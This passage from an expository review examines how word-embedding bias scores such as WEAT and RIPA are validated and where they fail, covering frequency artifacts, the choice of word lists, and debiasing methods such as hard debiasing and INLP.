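All of these relationships are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in strength. The first corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. (The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives the correlation as 0.50, which appears to be r² rather than r.) An r² of 0.123 leaves almost 88% of the variation unexplained. The last result is the most interesting because it concerns change. Where the students' views of Chinese people shifted, the associations in print tended to shift too, although this result is based on 15 traits at most.

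Garg and colleagues also checked whether a score means the same thing in different decades. A single line fitted to all the decades gave an r² of 0.236, and adding an adjustment for each decade raised it only to 0.298. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score of the occupations moved steadily towards zero as more women entered them. In every decade, though, occupations with equal numbers of men and women still scored closer to the male terms. That could reflect prejudice or the older habit of writing "he" for a person of either sex.

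If the scores are reliable, researchers can use them to study periods without surveys. Garg and colleagues found that adjectives such as "intelligent" and "logical" became slightly more associated with women after 1960, while words about appearance showed no significant trend. They acknowledge that they could not check these findings directly. Researchers still use the method and now pay more attention to word choice. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applies WEAT to Japanese text year by year and resamples repeatedly to account for the scores' sensitivity to the word lists.

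### Learned fact or prejudice

For occupations with both kinds of data, Garg and colleagues compared the Google News scores with women's share of the jobs and with the crowd ratings that Bolukbasi's team had collected. The scores matched the ratings more closely (r² = 0.655) than the job shares (r² = 0.452). Garg and colleagues then used the job shares to predict both the scores and the ratings, and the errors of the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81. When an occupation was closer to the female terms than its share of women predicted, people also tended to rate it as more stereotypically female than that share predicted.

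This is the best evidence in the study that embeddings contain stereotypes as well as employment facts. The 2017 preprint by Garg and colleagues also included a regression on both the ratings and the job shares, in which only the ratings remained significant, but the published article omits it. The errors may also agree partly because the job shares are a poor benchmark. They describe a single year, while the news articles span several, and census categories don't correspond neatly to single words. If the figure for an occupation is misleading, the embedding and the crowd could both differ from it in the same direction even if neither reflects prejudice.

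A match with employment statistics is even harder to interpret. For example, one collection of hospital articles might mention nurses in passing, nine out of ten of them women, while another might praise nursing as a woman's natural calling. Embeddings trained on either collection would place "nurse" near "she" and could show the same high correlation with the census. We can't use the correlation to distinguish a learned fact from a prejudice, because both link nursing with women. The fact and the prejudice can also cause each other, since a stereotype can keep men out of nursing and so become more accurate.

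Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call associations that match the real world "veridical". Such an association can still do harm, as the link between nurses and women would if a tool used it to rank job applicants.

Comparisons between countries also give reason not to treat the scores as a measure of how badly a society treats women. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied translated WEAT lists to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. If the scores were such a measure, the pattern in that title would mean that richer countries treat women worse.

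A partial remedy is to validate a test separately for each use. Bao (2024) did this for a test in which a language model fills in a blank in a sentence. Some of the studies checked the test against facts, and others checked it against attitudes or stereotypes. These checks at least show which outside measures the scores can match.

### A match that came from name frequency

Scores can also match an outside measure for reasons unrelated to what people write about a group. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas, then continued the training separately for each area on 500,000 local tweets, which gave every area its own embedding. They ran WEAT on each embedding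 with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score meant a stronger anti-Black association.

They compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes or conditions in the same areas. The figures below are standardized coefficients, which equal ordinary correlations when there are no controls. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Measure | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
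|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (average IAT score) | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (self-reported warmth) | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Three of the five correlations in the first column have the wrong sign. Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had less anti-Black embeddings. But a researcher who had looked only at the IAT would have concluded that the validation succeeded. The IAT correlation held after adding many standard controls, including poverty, education and population density, with a coefficient of 0.22.

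None of the five relationships remained significant once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often distinctively Black names appeared relative to White ones. They argue that embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, and that people use negative words less often than positive ones, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas get high scores whatever their residents write. The Black share of the population is also related to many of the attitude measures, which produces the correlations.

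The evidence is stronger for implicit bias, whose coefficient fell by about three quarters, than for segregation, whose coefficient only shrank from −0.19 to −0.12. A coefficient can also lose significance without falling to zero. Still, the study shows that a score can correlate with real prejudice while mainly measuring how rare some names are.

Van Loon and colleagues say this problem might affect research such as Garg's study. In the embedding for 1910, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". Garg and colleagues attribute the change to immigration and shifting attitudes. But immigration probably also made the surnames more common in print, and that alone could have moved them away from negative words. Van Loon and colleagues did not test the historical embeddings, so it is unclear how much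 of the change the surnames' frequency explains.

Word frequency doesn't account for every result. In *America's racial framework of superiority and Americanness embedded in natural language*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) trained an embedding on a billion words of American English. They compared four racial and ethnic groups in pairs on their association with superiority and with being American. Eleven of the twelve comparisons fitted a model of racial stereotypes from earlier research. The exception was that Asian people were more strongly associated with being American than Hispanic people were, whereas people's ratings in a prior study had shown no significant difference. When the researchers used a measure less sensitive to word frequency, two of the superiority results changed, including the one that placed White people above Asian people. All the Americanness results kept the same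 direction.

### Asking readers

A match with census data is the wrong test when researchers want to find where news coverage departs from reality. They need to know whether readers notice the association that the score measures. Müller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, using German news sentences about Italians, whose portrayal an earlier analysis had found to be balanced.

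The researchers looked for pairs of sentences that link Italians to an emotion through a third word. For example, one sentence mentions an Italian actor, and another calls an actor's performance admirable. They collected 347 pairs for admiration, 347 for fear and 347 neutral ones. They found too few sentences linking Italians to fear, so they took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

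They then removed every other mention of Italians from the full news collection, inserted one of the three sets and trained a new GloVe embedding. They did this 100 times for each set, because the vector for a word with only about 300 mentions is unstable. The typical score leaned towards admiration with the first set, towards fear with the second, and fell in between with the neutral set.

Finally, 1,937 people each read 50 of the sentences and rated how the text portrayed Italians. The ratings matched eight of the nine predictions the article reports. The ninth was that readers of the admiration sentences would see less fear than readers of the neutral ones, and they did not. The type of sentence accounted for 16% to 21% of the variation in the ratings, while the researchers had planned for 2%.

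This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and both the scores and the readers' impressions changed. However, readers saw the linked sentences within a few pages, whereas in real news they would be scattered across articles. The fear sentences also contained openly fearful words, so some readers may have responded to the general mood rather than to what the text implied about Italians. Müller and colleagues note that they tested only one group, that their readers were unusually well educated, and that the results don't show how large a difference in scores a reader would notice.

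### What agreement leaves open

Even when a WEAT score agrees with human data, it may not be clear which association produced the agreement. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, replaced the cosines with a measure of how often words occur near each other in 67 million words of web text. Nine of the ten original WEAT associations were still significant. When they examined the associations within each score separately, men's names were linked equally to career and family words. The stereotype came entirely from women's names, which were linked more to family than to career, but the overall score would have been positive whichever group's names had produced it.

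Apsel and Jones argue that their results support theories that implicit biases reflect regularities in the environment rather than personal attitudes. The results show that a person could learn the stereotypes from text, but not that people learn them that way. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) noted that little research had examined how accurately biases in language predict implicit attitudes.

Agreement across a whole list is also weak evidence about any single word. In the decade embeddings, "hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top 100 in 1990, which seems to fit its changing use. But in the Google News vectors, it is more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is. Garg and colleagues warn against relying on individual rankings. The same problem occurs with newer models. Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama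 models to rate the gender associations of German phrases. The models' ratings matched people's ratings overall but differed systematically on individual items.

Correlations with outside data can show that the scores are not just noise and that a model encodes information about the world, but not that the model, or software built on it, uses that information. Testing this requires changing the association in the model, or an applicant's gender in the input, and checking whether the decisions change.

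## What mathematical analysis shows about the scores

Van Loon and colleagues needed outside data to discover that WEAT scores can reflect how rare a name is, but other faults follow from the formulas alone. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that WEAT can give a neutral word a biased score when the attribute words differ in frequency. They also proved that the effect size is always 2 or −2 when each list holds a single word, however small the underlying difference. They concluded that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and proposed a replacement.

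### How word frequency enters the cosine

In the proof, Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased towards a pair such as "man" and "woman" if its cells for the two words in the co-occurrence table are equal. For skip-gram, the table holds pointwise mutual information, so an unbiased word makes up the same share of the words around "man" as of the words around "woman".

They then assume that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and that each word's context vector is its own vector multiplied by a constant. An unbiased word w then has the same dot product with both attribute words, x and y. But WEAT uses cosines, and with one attribute word on each side its association score is:

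s(w, x, y) = (1 / |w|) × [ (w · x) / |x| − (w · y) / |y| ]

If the dot products are equal and nonzero, the score is zero only when the vectors for x and y have the same length. Earlier research found that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of its frequency. So an unbiased word scores zero only if x and y are equally frequent in the text.

Suppose that w has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both x and y, whose lengths are 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, so w seems to lean towards x by 0.05 even though the dot products are equal. The difference in length can also hide a bias. If the dot product with y were 2.5, both cosines would be 0.25 and the score would be zero, although w is more closely associated with y in the text. The proposition therefore shows that WEAT can be wrong in either direction, but not that it systematically overestimates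 bias.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most texts. They expect more trouble with looser lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. But *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) shows that some gendered pairs are far from equal in the English Wikipedia. "Man" is almost twice as frequent as "woman", and "he" occurs 11.8 million times against 3.5 million for "she", though "boy" and "girl" are close, at about 124,000 and 142,000 occurrences.

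To test whether such gaps matter in practice, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word had any real association with either gender. They made five shuffled versions, trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on them, and scored each word by its average cosine with eight female terms minus its average cosine with eight male terms. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still scored as strongly male on average in both kinds of embedding. In GloVe, rare words scored as female. These scores are strong evidence that the measure is faulty.

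In a second experiment, reported in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of a single word. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences were left, while "she" stayed at more than three million. They then scored each word by its cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". In GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". The pairs african–european and rich–poor gave similar results. The experiment shows that frequency alone can reverse a ranking, though under extreme conditions, since "she" ended up some 300 times as frequent as "he".

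Division by length probably doesn't fully explain why the similarities depend on word frequency. The similarities in shuffled text still depended on frequency when the team replaced the cosine with a measure based on straight-line distance, and frequency was closely tied to the main directions in which the vectors differed. The team suggests choosing attribute words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match, though both are hard with long lists.

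Another option is to compute the score from counts instead of vectors, as the logarithm of P(w | A) / P(w | B), where P(w | A) is the probability of finding w near a word in A. In the shuffled text, this score didn't vary clearly with frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It is noisy for rare words and misses associations made through synonyms.

### An effect size that is always 2

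The proposition about single words takes three lines to derive. Let s₁ and s₂ be the association scores of the only word in each target list:

mean = (s₁ + s₂) / 2, so each score lies |s₁ − s₂| / 2 away from it

standard deviation = |s₁ − s₂| / 2

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

The size of the difference cancels out, leaving only its sign. (With the sample formula for the standard deviation, the result would always be 1.41 or −1.41.) The derivation does not depend on the number of attribute words, so adding more would not help.

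Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to get contradictory results about household objects and pets. A positive effect size means the first target word is closer to the first attribute word.

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0.0 | "door" is more male |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
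| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0 | "dog" is more female |

The last row is the most telling, because a difference of 0.001 produces the largest possible effect size.

The p-values of zero are weak evidence, because two words can be split between two lists in only two ways, the real split and its reverse. The published formula counts only splits with a strictly larger statistic than the real one, so a positive result always gets a p-value of 0 and a negative one always gets 0.5. If we also count the real split, as in the example with four names, the p-values become 0.5 and 1, and none of these results is significant.

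The main reply to the proposition is that nobody had used WEAT with one-word lists. Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from earlier psychology studies, and even the shortest had six words, so one-word lists are an extreme case. *The SAME score* (2022) proves that with longer lists, the effect size reaches its limit only if all the words within each target list have the same association score, so the value of 1.81 for names and careers in GloVe was not automatic. Caliskan and colleagues also could not tune their existing lists the way one can tune a one-word list by choosing between "feminine" and "woman". This reply does not answer the proposition about frequency, which applies to lists of any length.

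Longer lists also allow the opposite error. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the effect size can be zero even when individual words are associated with an attribute, so a low effect size does not guarantee that an embedding is free of bias. Suppose one target list holds "nurse" and "engineer", the other holds "receptionist" and "carpenter", and in each list one word scores 0.10 towards women and the other 0.10 towards men. Both lists average zero, so the effect size is zero even though all four words are gendered.

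### Different patterns behind the same score

WEAT compares two differences, so a large positive score can arise in several ways. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) distinguishes these cases with a three-level test. The first level is the ordinary WEAT effect size. The second gives each target list its own effect size, which shows whether that list is closer to attribute A or attribute B, regardless of the other list. This is like a WEFAT score for a list of words instead of a single occupation. The third level reports the average cosine between each target list and each attribute list, the four values on which the other two levels are based.

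Wolfe and colleagues applied the test to the GloVe vectors and word lists that Caliskan and colleagues had used. In the table, a positive number in the last two columns means the list is closer to the first attribute, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. All the overall effect sizes are significant.

| Target lists | Attributes | Overall | First list alone | Second list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
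| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 |

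People usually read a WEAT result as if it had the pattern in the first row, where each list is tied to a different attribute. Only the flowers/insects and instruments/weapons tests had that pattern, and none of the tests about social groups did. Old people's names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but slightly less so than young people's names. The career result came almost entirely from female names, which agrees with what Apsel and Jones later found from co-occurrence counts.

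Very small differences in cosine can produce a large effect size. The mathematics words had an average cosine of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, while the arts words averaged 0.23 and 0.24. These differences of 0.01 produced an effect size of 1.05. The African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with both pleasant and unpleasant words, so they were hardly related to either. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that such names were too rare in the training text, and that more representative text might be a better remedy than deleting hostile passages.

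The distinction also matters for historical research. Wolfe and colleagues ran the mathematics and arts test on embeddings of books from the 1810s to the 1990s. From the 1810s to the 1930s, the arts words were nearly always significantly closer to female terms. The overall effect size fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, but in the 1990s neither list was significantly associated with either gender. The rise in effect size is therefore not enough to show that an old stereotype had returned.

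The separate scores call for caution for two reasons. First, a result that is not significant is weak evidence that no association exists, especially when an attribute list has only seven or eight words. Second, zero is an unreliable neutral point for a single list. If pleasant words are more frequent than unpleasant ones, the frequency effect could shift the scores for every group of names in the same direction, which might be why young and old names both came out as pleasant. The original WEAT has the advantage of comparing two lists, which removes such a shift when it affects both equally.

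### A replacement and what it found

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words x and y, it is the dot product of a word's vector with the direction from y to x:

RIPA(w) = w · b, where b = (x − y) / |x − y|

With several pairs, b is computed in the same way as the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, except that all the word vectors keep their original lengths. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it from a theorem about removing bias from vectors. Under the same idealized conditions as before, a word's RIPA in a skip-gram embedding is:

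RIPA(w) = C × log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ]

C depends only on x and y, so the score is zero exactly when w is equally common around both words, whatever their frequencies. RIPA has no significance test because the chance of a spurious association depends on how often the words occurred together, which can't be determined from the vectors alone.

Comparing the two sides of the RIPA formula shows what training did to the association, because the left side comes from the finished vectors and the right side from counts in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The figures below are average absolute values.

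| Words | In the text | In the embedding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" (164) | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" (68) | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral, chosen at random (200) | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

Most of the vocabulary is neutral words, and on average skip-gram did not make these more gendered than they were in the text. It did amplify gender in the other two groups. The association of "nurse" with women rose from 0.190 in the text to 1.047 in the embedding. Individual words varied a good deal, and "doctor" became less gendered.

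The text figures depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate. But a wrong estimate would change the figures for all three groups by a similar factor, so it can't easily explain why two groups grew and the third did not. The choice of words is a bigger concern. The stereotyped words came from the analogies of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used a program to find them in another word2vec embedding. Words picked for being gendered in one embedding are likely to be gendered in a similar one, which could exaggerate the gap.

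Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to what they call second-order similarity. Two words, such as "Toronto" and "Melbourne", can end up close together in the embedding because they share neighbours in the text, even if they seldom occur together. If "nurse" appears in the same kinds of sentence as words for women, compression will pull them together. Whether this is distortion depends on what "gendered in the text" means. The count covers only words that occur near each other, so some of the amplification may come from links that the count misses.

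### Choosing the words

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to be robust to the choice of pair, so that "king" and "queen" would work about as well as "man" and "woman". This holds if all the pairs have nearly the same difference vector. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested this expectation in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* by scoring 320 occupations in the Google News vectors with each of the ten standard pairs on its own. "Surgeon" had a male-leaning RIPA score with "she" and "he" but a female-leaning one with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs.

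Agreement among the pairs was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.45 for the cosine score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Changing the pair moved an occupation's RIPA score by at least one standard deviation 66% of the time, compared with 69% for the cosine score. RIPA therefore did no better than the cosine score it was meant to replace. These results count more against relying on one pair than against the original tests, which average over several words.

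Averaging seems to help. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings from different random starting numbers for each of six combinations of text and method. Most words got similar scores each time, and the eight words in a WEAT list such as "career" or "science" mostly behaved alike. There were exceptions, such as the mathematics list, which was consistent in posts from a science forum but not in posts from a history forum.

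Du and colleagues also compared the cosine score, RIPA and the number of a word's nearest neighbours that lean male or female. The three agreed poorly by their main measure of agreement. Yet the correlations between the scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so the methods rank words similarly and differ more in how a word's score changes from one gender pair to another.

A word list can be consistent and still not represent the intended concept. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from the social sciences. One list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so any test that used it to measure whether women are associated with domestic work would partly measure whether women are associated with mothers. Lists of Black and White surnames both included "Harris"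 and "Robinson".

Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women negatively, and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists for reviews of romance novels but differed widely for reviews of history and biography. Some of this variation is unsurprising, since one list consisted of words like "sister" and "daughter" and another of words like "nanny" and "socialite". But published research had used all six as lists of female words, and the scholar's conclusion would depend on which one she copied. Lists borrowed from psychology may also not suit a new collection of text.

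The choice of distance measure also affects the results. Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, repeated the ten original tests on GloVe and found nine significant biases with the cosine but three with Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the attribute words are spread in each direction. It is unclear which count is more accurate, because they had to estimate that spread across 300 dimensions from short word lists extended with synonyms.

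Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec vectors of seven sizes, from 20 to 1,000 numbers per word. The effect size for names and careers varied little across these sizes (mean 1.85, standard deviation 0.04), while the effect size for flowers and insects, the association that nobody disputes, varied much more (mean 1.12, standard deviation 0.55).

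## Experiments that remove a biased association

Because a bias score can miss an association, a low score is only weak evidence that the association has been removed. Starting in 2016, researchers edited embeddings to remove gender information. Others were often able to recover it from the edited vectors, even where the original measure of bias had fallen to zero.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known repair, hard debiasing, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. It begins by finding the gender direction g from the ten gender pairs. The next step, neutralizing, takes every word that ought to be neutral, removes the part of its vector that lies along g, and scales the rest back to length 1:

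new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The last step, equalizing, changes pairs that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". The words in such a pair differ in more than gender, so a neutralized word can still be closer to one of them. In an invented example whose first number is the gender direction, suppose that "babysit" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) after neutralizing, "grandmother" is (0.28, 0.96, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). "Babysit" has a cosine of 0.58 with "grandmother" but only 0.48 with "grandfather". Equalizing gives both words their average outside the gender direction, ν, and places them at equal distances on either side of it:

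new pair = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

Here ν is (0, 0.88, 0), and the new vectors are (0.475, 0.88, 0) and (−0.475, 0.88, 0). "Babysit" now has a cosine of 0.53 with each.

Hard debiasing makes every neutralized word exactly as close to one word of an equalized pair as to the other, but it also removes some useful distinctions. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and equalizing the two words erases that difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a softer version that keeps more of the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

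After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the program's top 150 analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The embedding then completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

The team checked indirect bias, the similarity between gender-neutral words that comes from gender, only by example. "Infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" among the five occupations nearest "softball", but "bookkeeper" remained.

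### Recovering gender from the debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained in the hard-debiased vectors and in gender-neutral GloVe. Zhao and colleagues had made gender-neutral GloVe in 2018 by changing GloVe's training to gather gender information in each vector's last number, which users can delete, and to push the rest of each neutral word's vector towards a right angle with the gender direction.

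Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition. They labelled each remaining word male or female by its leaning in the original embedding, then tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors. In one test, they used a clustering program to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by the closeness of their vectors, without the labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also measured the share of each word's nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male, and correlated it with the word's own original leaning.

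| Test | Word2vec, original | Word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests, on career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. They represented gender with first names because the repairs had dealt well with words such as "girl" and "brother". All three associations were still significant in both embeddings, though the science and arts association was only barely significant in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047).

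An invented example shows why so much survives. Let the first number again be the gender direction:

nurse = (0.3, 0.9, 0.316)

receptionist = (0.3, 0.9, −0.316)

Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.09 + 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.80. Deleting the first number and rescaling gives a cosine of 0.71 / 0.91 = 0.78. Neither word leans towards "she" any more, but they are almost as close to each other as before. If "carpenter", which leaned male, has 0.1 as its second number, a classifier trained on the old labels of "nurse" and "carpenter" can learn that a high second number goes with "female". It will then label "receptionist" correctly.

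Gender contributes little to the similarity of most word pairs because its contribution is the product of the two words' cosines with the gender direction, which are usually small. The 327 occupations had an average cosine of 0.08 with that direction, so gender contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to the similarity of two words at the average. Removing the gender component leaves close neighbours close, but it can matter for a pair that was barely similar, which may be why "receptionist" lost two thirds of its similarity to "softball".

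The clusters may reflect topics more than gender. The most female words in the word2vec test included "bra", "petite" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding separates clothing from sport. The tests also used the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so the accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary ones. The grouping is still a practical concern, whatever its cause. Gonen and Goldberg describe a résumé classifier that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer men. It can do this without the word "he" if other words in a résumé still group by gender.

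They expected the same outcome from adversarial debiasing but did not test it. This method trains the vectors against a second network trained to predict each word's gender score. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested it and got a clustering accuracy of 66%, compared with 88.9% after removing the she–he direction. The training text was a single short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words, so the result is weak evidence about embeddings of normal size.

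### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

In 2019, the year of *Lipstick on a Pig*, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removing directions from an embedding can be equivalent to training it on unbiased text. Their theorem starts from a set of word pairs, such as man–woman. It shares its assumptions with their analysis of WEAT, and again counts a word as unbiased if its two cells in the co-occurrence table are equal. For a word w and a pair x and y, the cells differ by:

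M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w · (x − y)

Here λ is the constant that turns word vectors into context vectors. Removing the component of w along x − y makes the dot product on the right zero, so the cells become equal. Doing this for every word outside the pairs gives the vectors that a text with equal cells would have produced.

The theorem requires the vectors to reproduce the table exactly, but real embeddings only approximate it. The vectors must also keep their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues first scaled them to length 1. With several pairs, one has to remove every direction that their differences span, but hard debiasing removes only the first principal component. Under the theorem, "queen" would also become equally associated with men and women, just as "nurse" would, so someone still has to list the words that should keep their gender.

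Even if all these conditions held, the result would not conflict with *Lipstick on a Pig*, because the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. With man–woman as the only pair, the theorem makes the cells for nurse–man and nurse–woman equal, but it need not change how strongly "nurse" goes with "receptionist" or "caregiver". A text in which half the nurses were men could still mention nurses and receptionists in the same sentences, and an embedding trained on it would still place the two words near each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't cover policeman–policewoman, whose difference vector may not match that of man–woman. They suggest this limit may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words.

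### Deleting documents

The theorem describes a hypothetical unbiased text. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) identified the documents in a real corpus that contributed most to a WEAT score and deleted them.

Retraining an embedding without each document in turn would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect of removing each one. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of smaller tables, one for each document. The method subtracts one document's counts and approximates how the vectors of the WEAT words would move, holding the context vectors fixed. It then recomputes the effect size, and the change is the document's estimated contribution to the bias.

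The main experiment used 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and the test that compares science and arts words with male and female terms. Most articles had almost no effect on the score. Those that raised it most were largely about male scientists and engineers, including obituaries of astronomers. One of those that lowered it most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, so a search for sentences that pair "she" with "poetry" would have missed them.

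To check the estimates, Brunet and colleagues deleted sets of documents, trained five new embeddings on what was left each time, and measured the bias again. They did this for two WEAT tests on both the newspaper and the Simple English Wikipedia. The predicted effect sizes closely matched the actual ones, with an r² of at least 0.985. Deleting the chosen documents changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 when documents were deleted at random.

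Removing 1,000 newspaper articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the sign of GloVe's effect size. Removing 10,000 articles lowered the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, although the team had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe. Performance on a standard analogy test did not noticeably change in either case.

The deletion experiments test what causes a WEAT score, which correlations with census data cannot do. It is less clear whether they show what causes a stereotype. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and the rarer a word was, the more the deletions moved it (r² = 0.828 with the logarithm of its frequency). A few articles can shift a rare word's vector and therefore the average for the whole list. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to manipulate WEAT. The deletions also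 moved the science and arts words along a gender direction, which confirms the change by another measure, but only for the same words. Neither result shows whether the rest of the vocabulary would still cluster by gender.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can find

Researchers designed later methods to prevent a classifier from predicting gender from the vectors at all, rather than to make words equally close to "he" and "she". They call this concept erasure.

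*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method for removing such associations, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, which uses a learned weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to predict whether a word leans male, female or neither. It then removes the directions the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

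Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the directions defined by the ten standard gender pairs. A linear classifier still identified the gender association of 80.7% of words after the pair directions were removed, compared with 54.4% after INLP. Much of the gender information lies in directions that people wouldn't think to name, so adding more obvious pairs is a poor way to extend the guarantee in the debiasing theorem.

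INLP also did better on the *Lipstick on a Pig* tests. The clusters no longer matched gender, and the three WEAT tests with names were no longer significant. But the neighbour correlation for occupations fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" may still have mostly male-leaning neighbours because it is near other science words, which originally leaned male.

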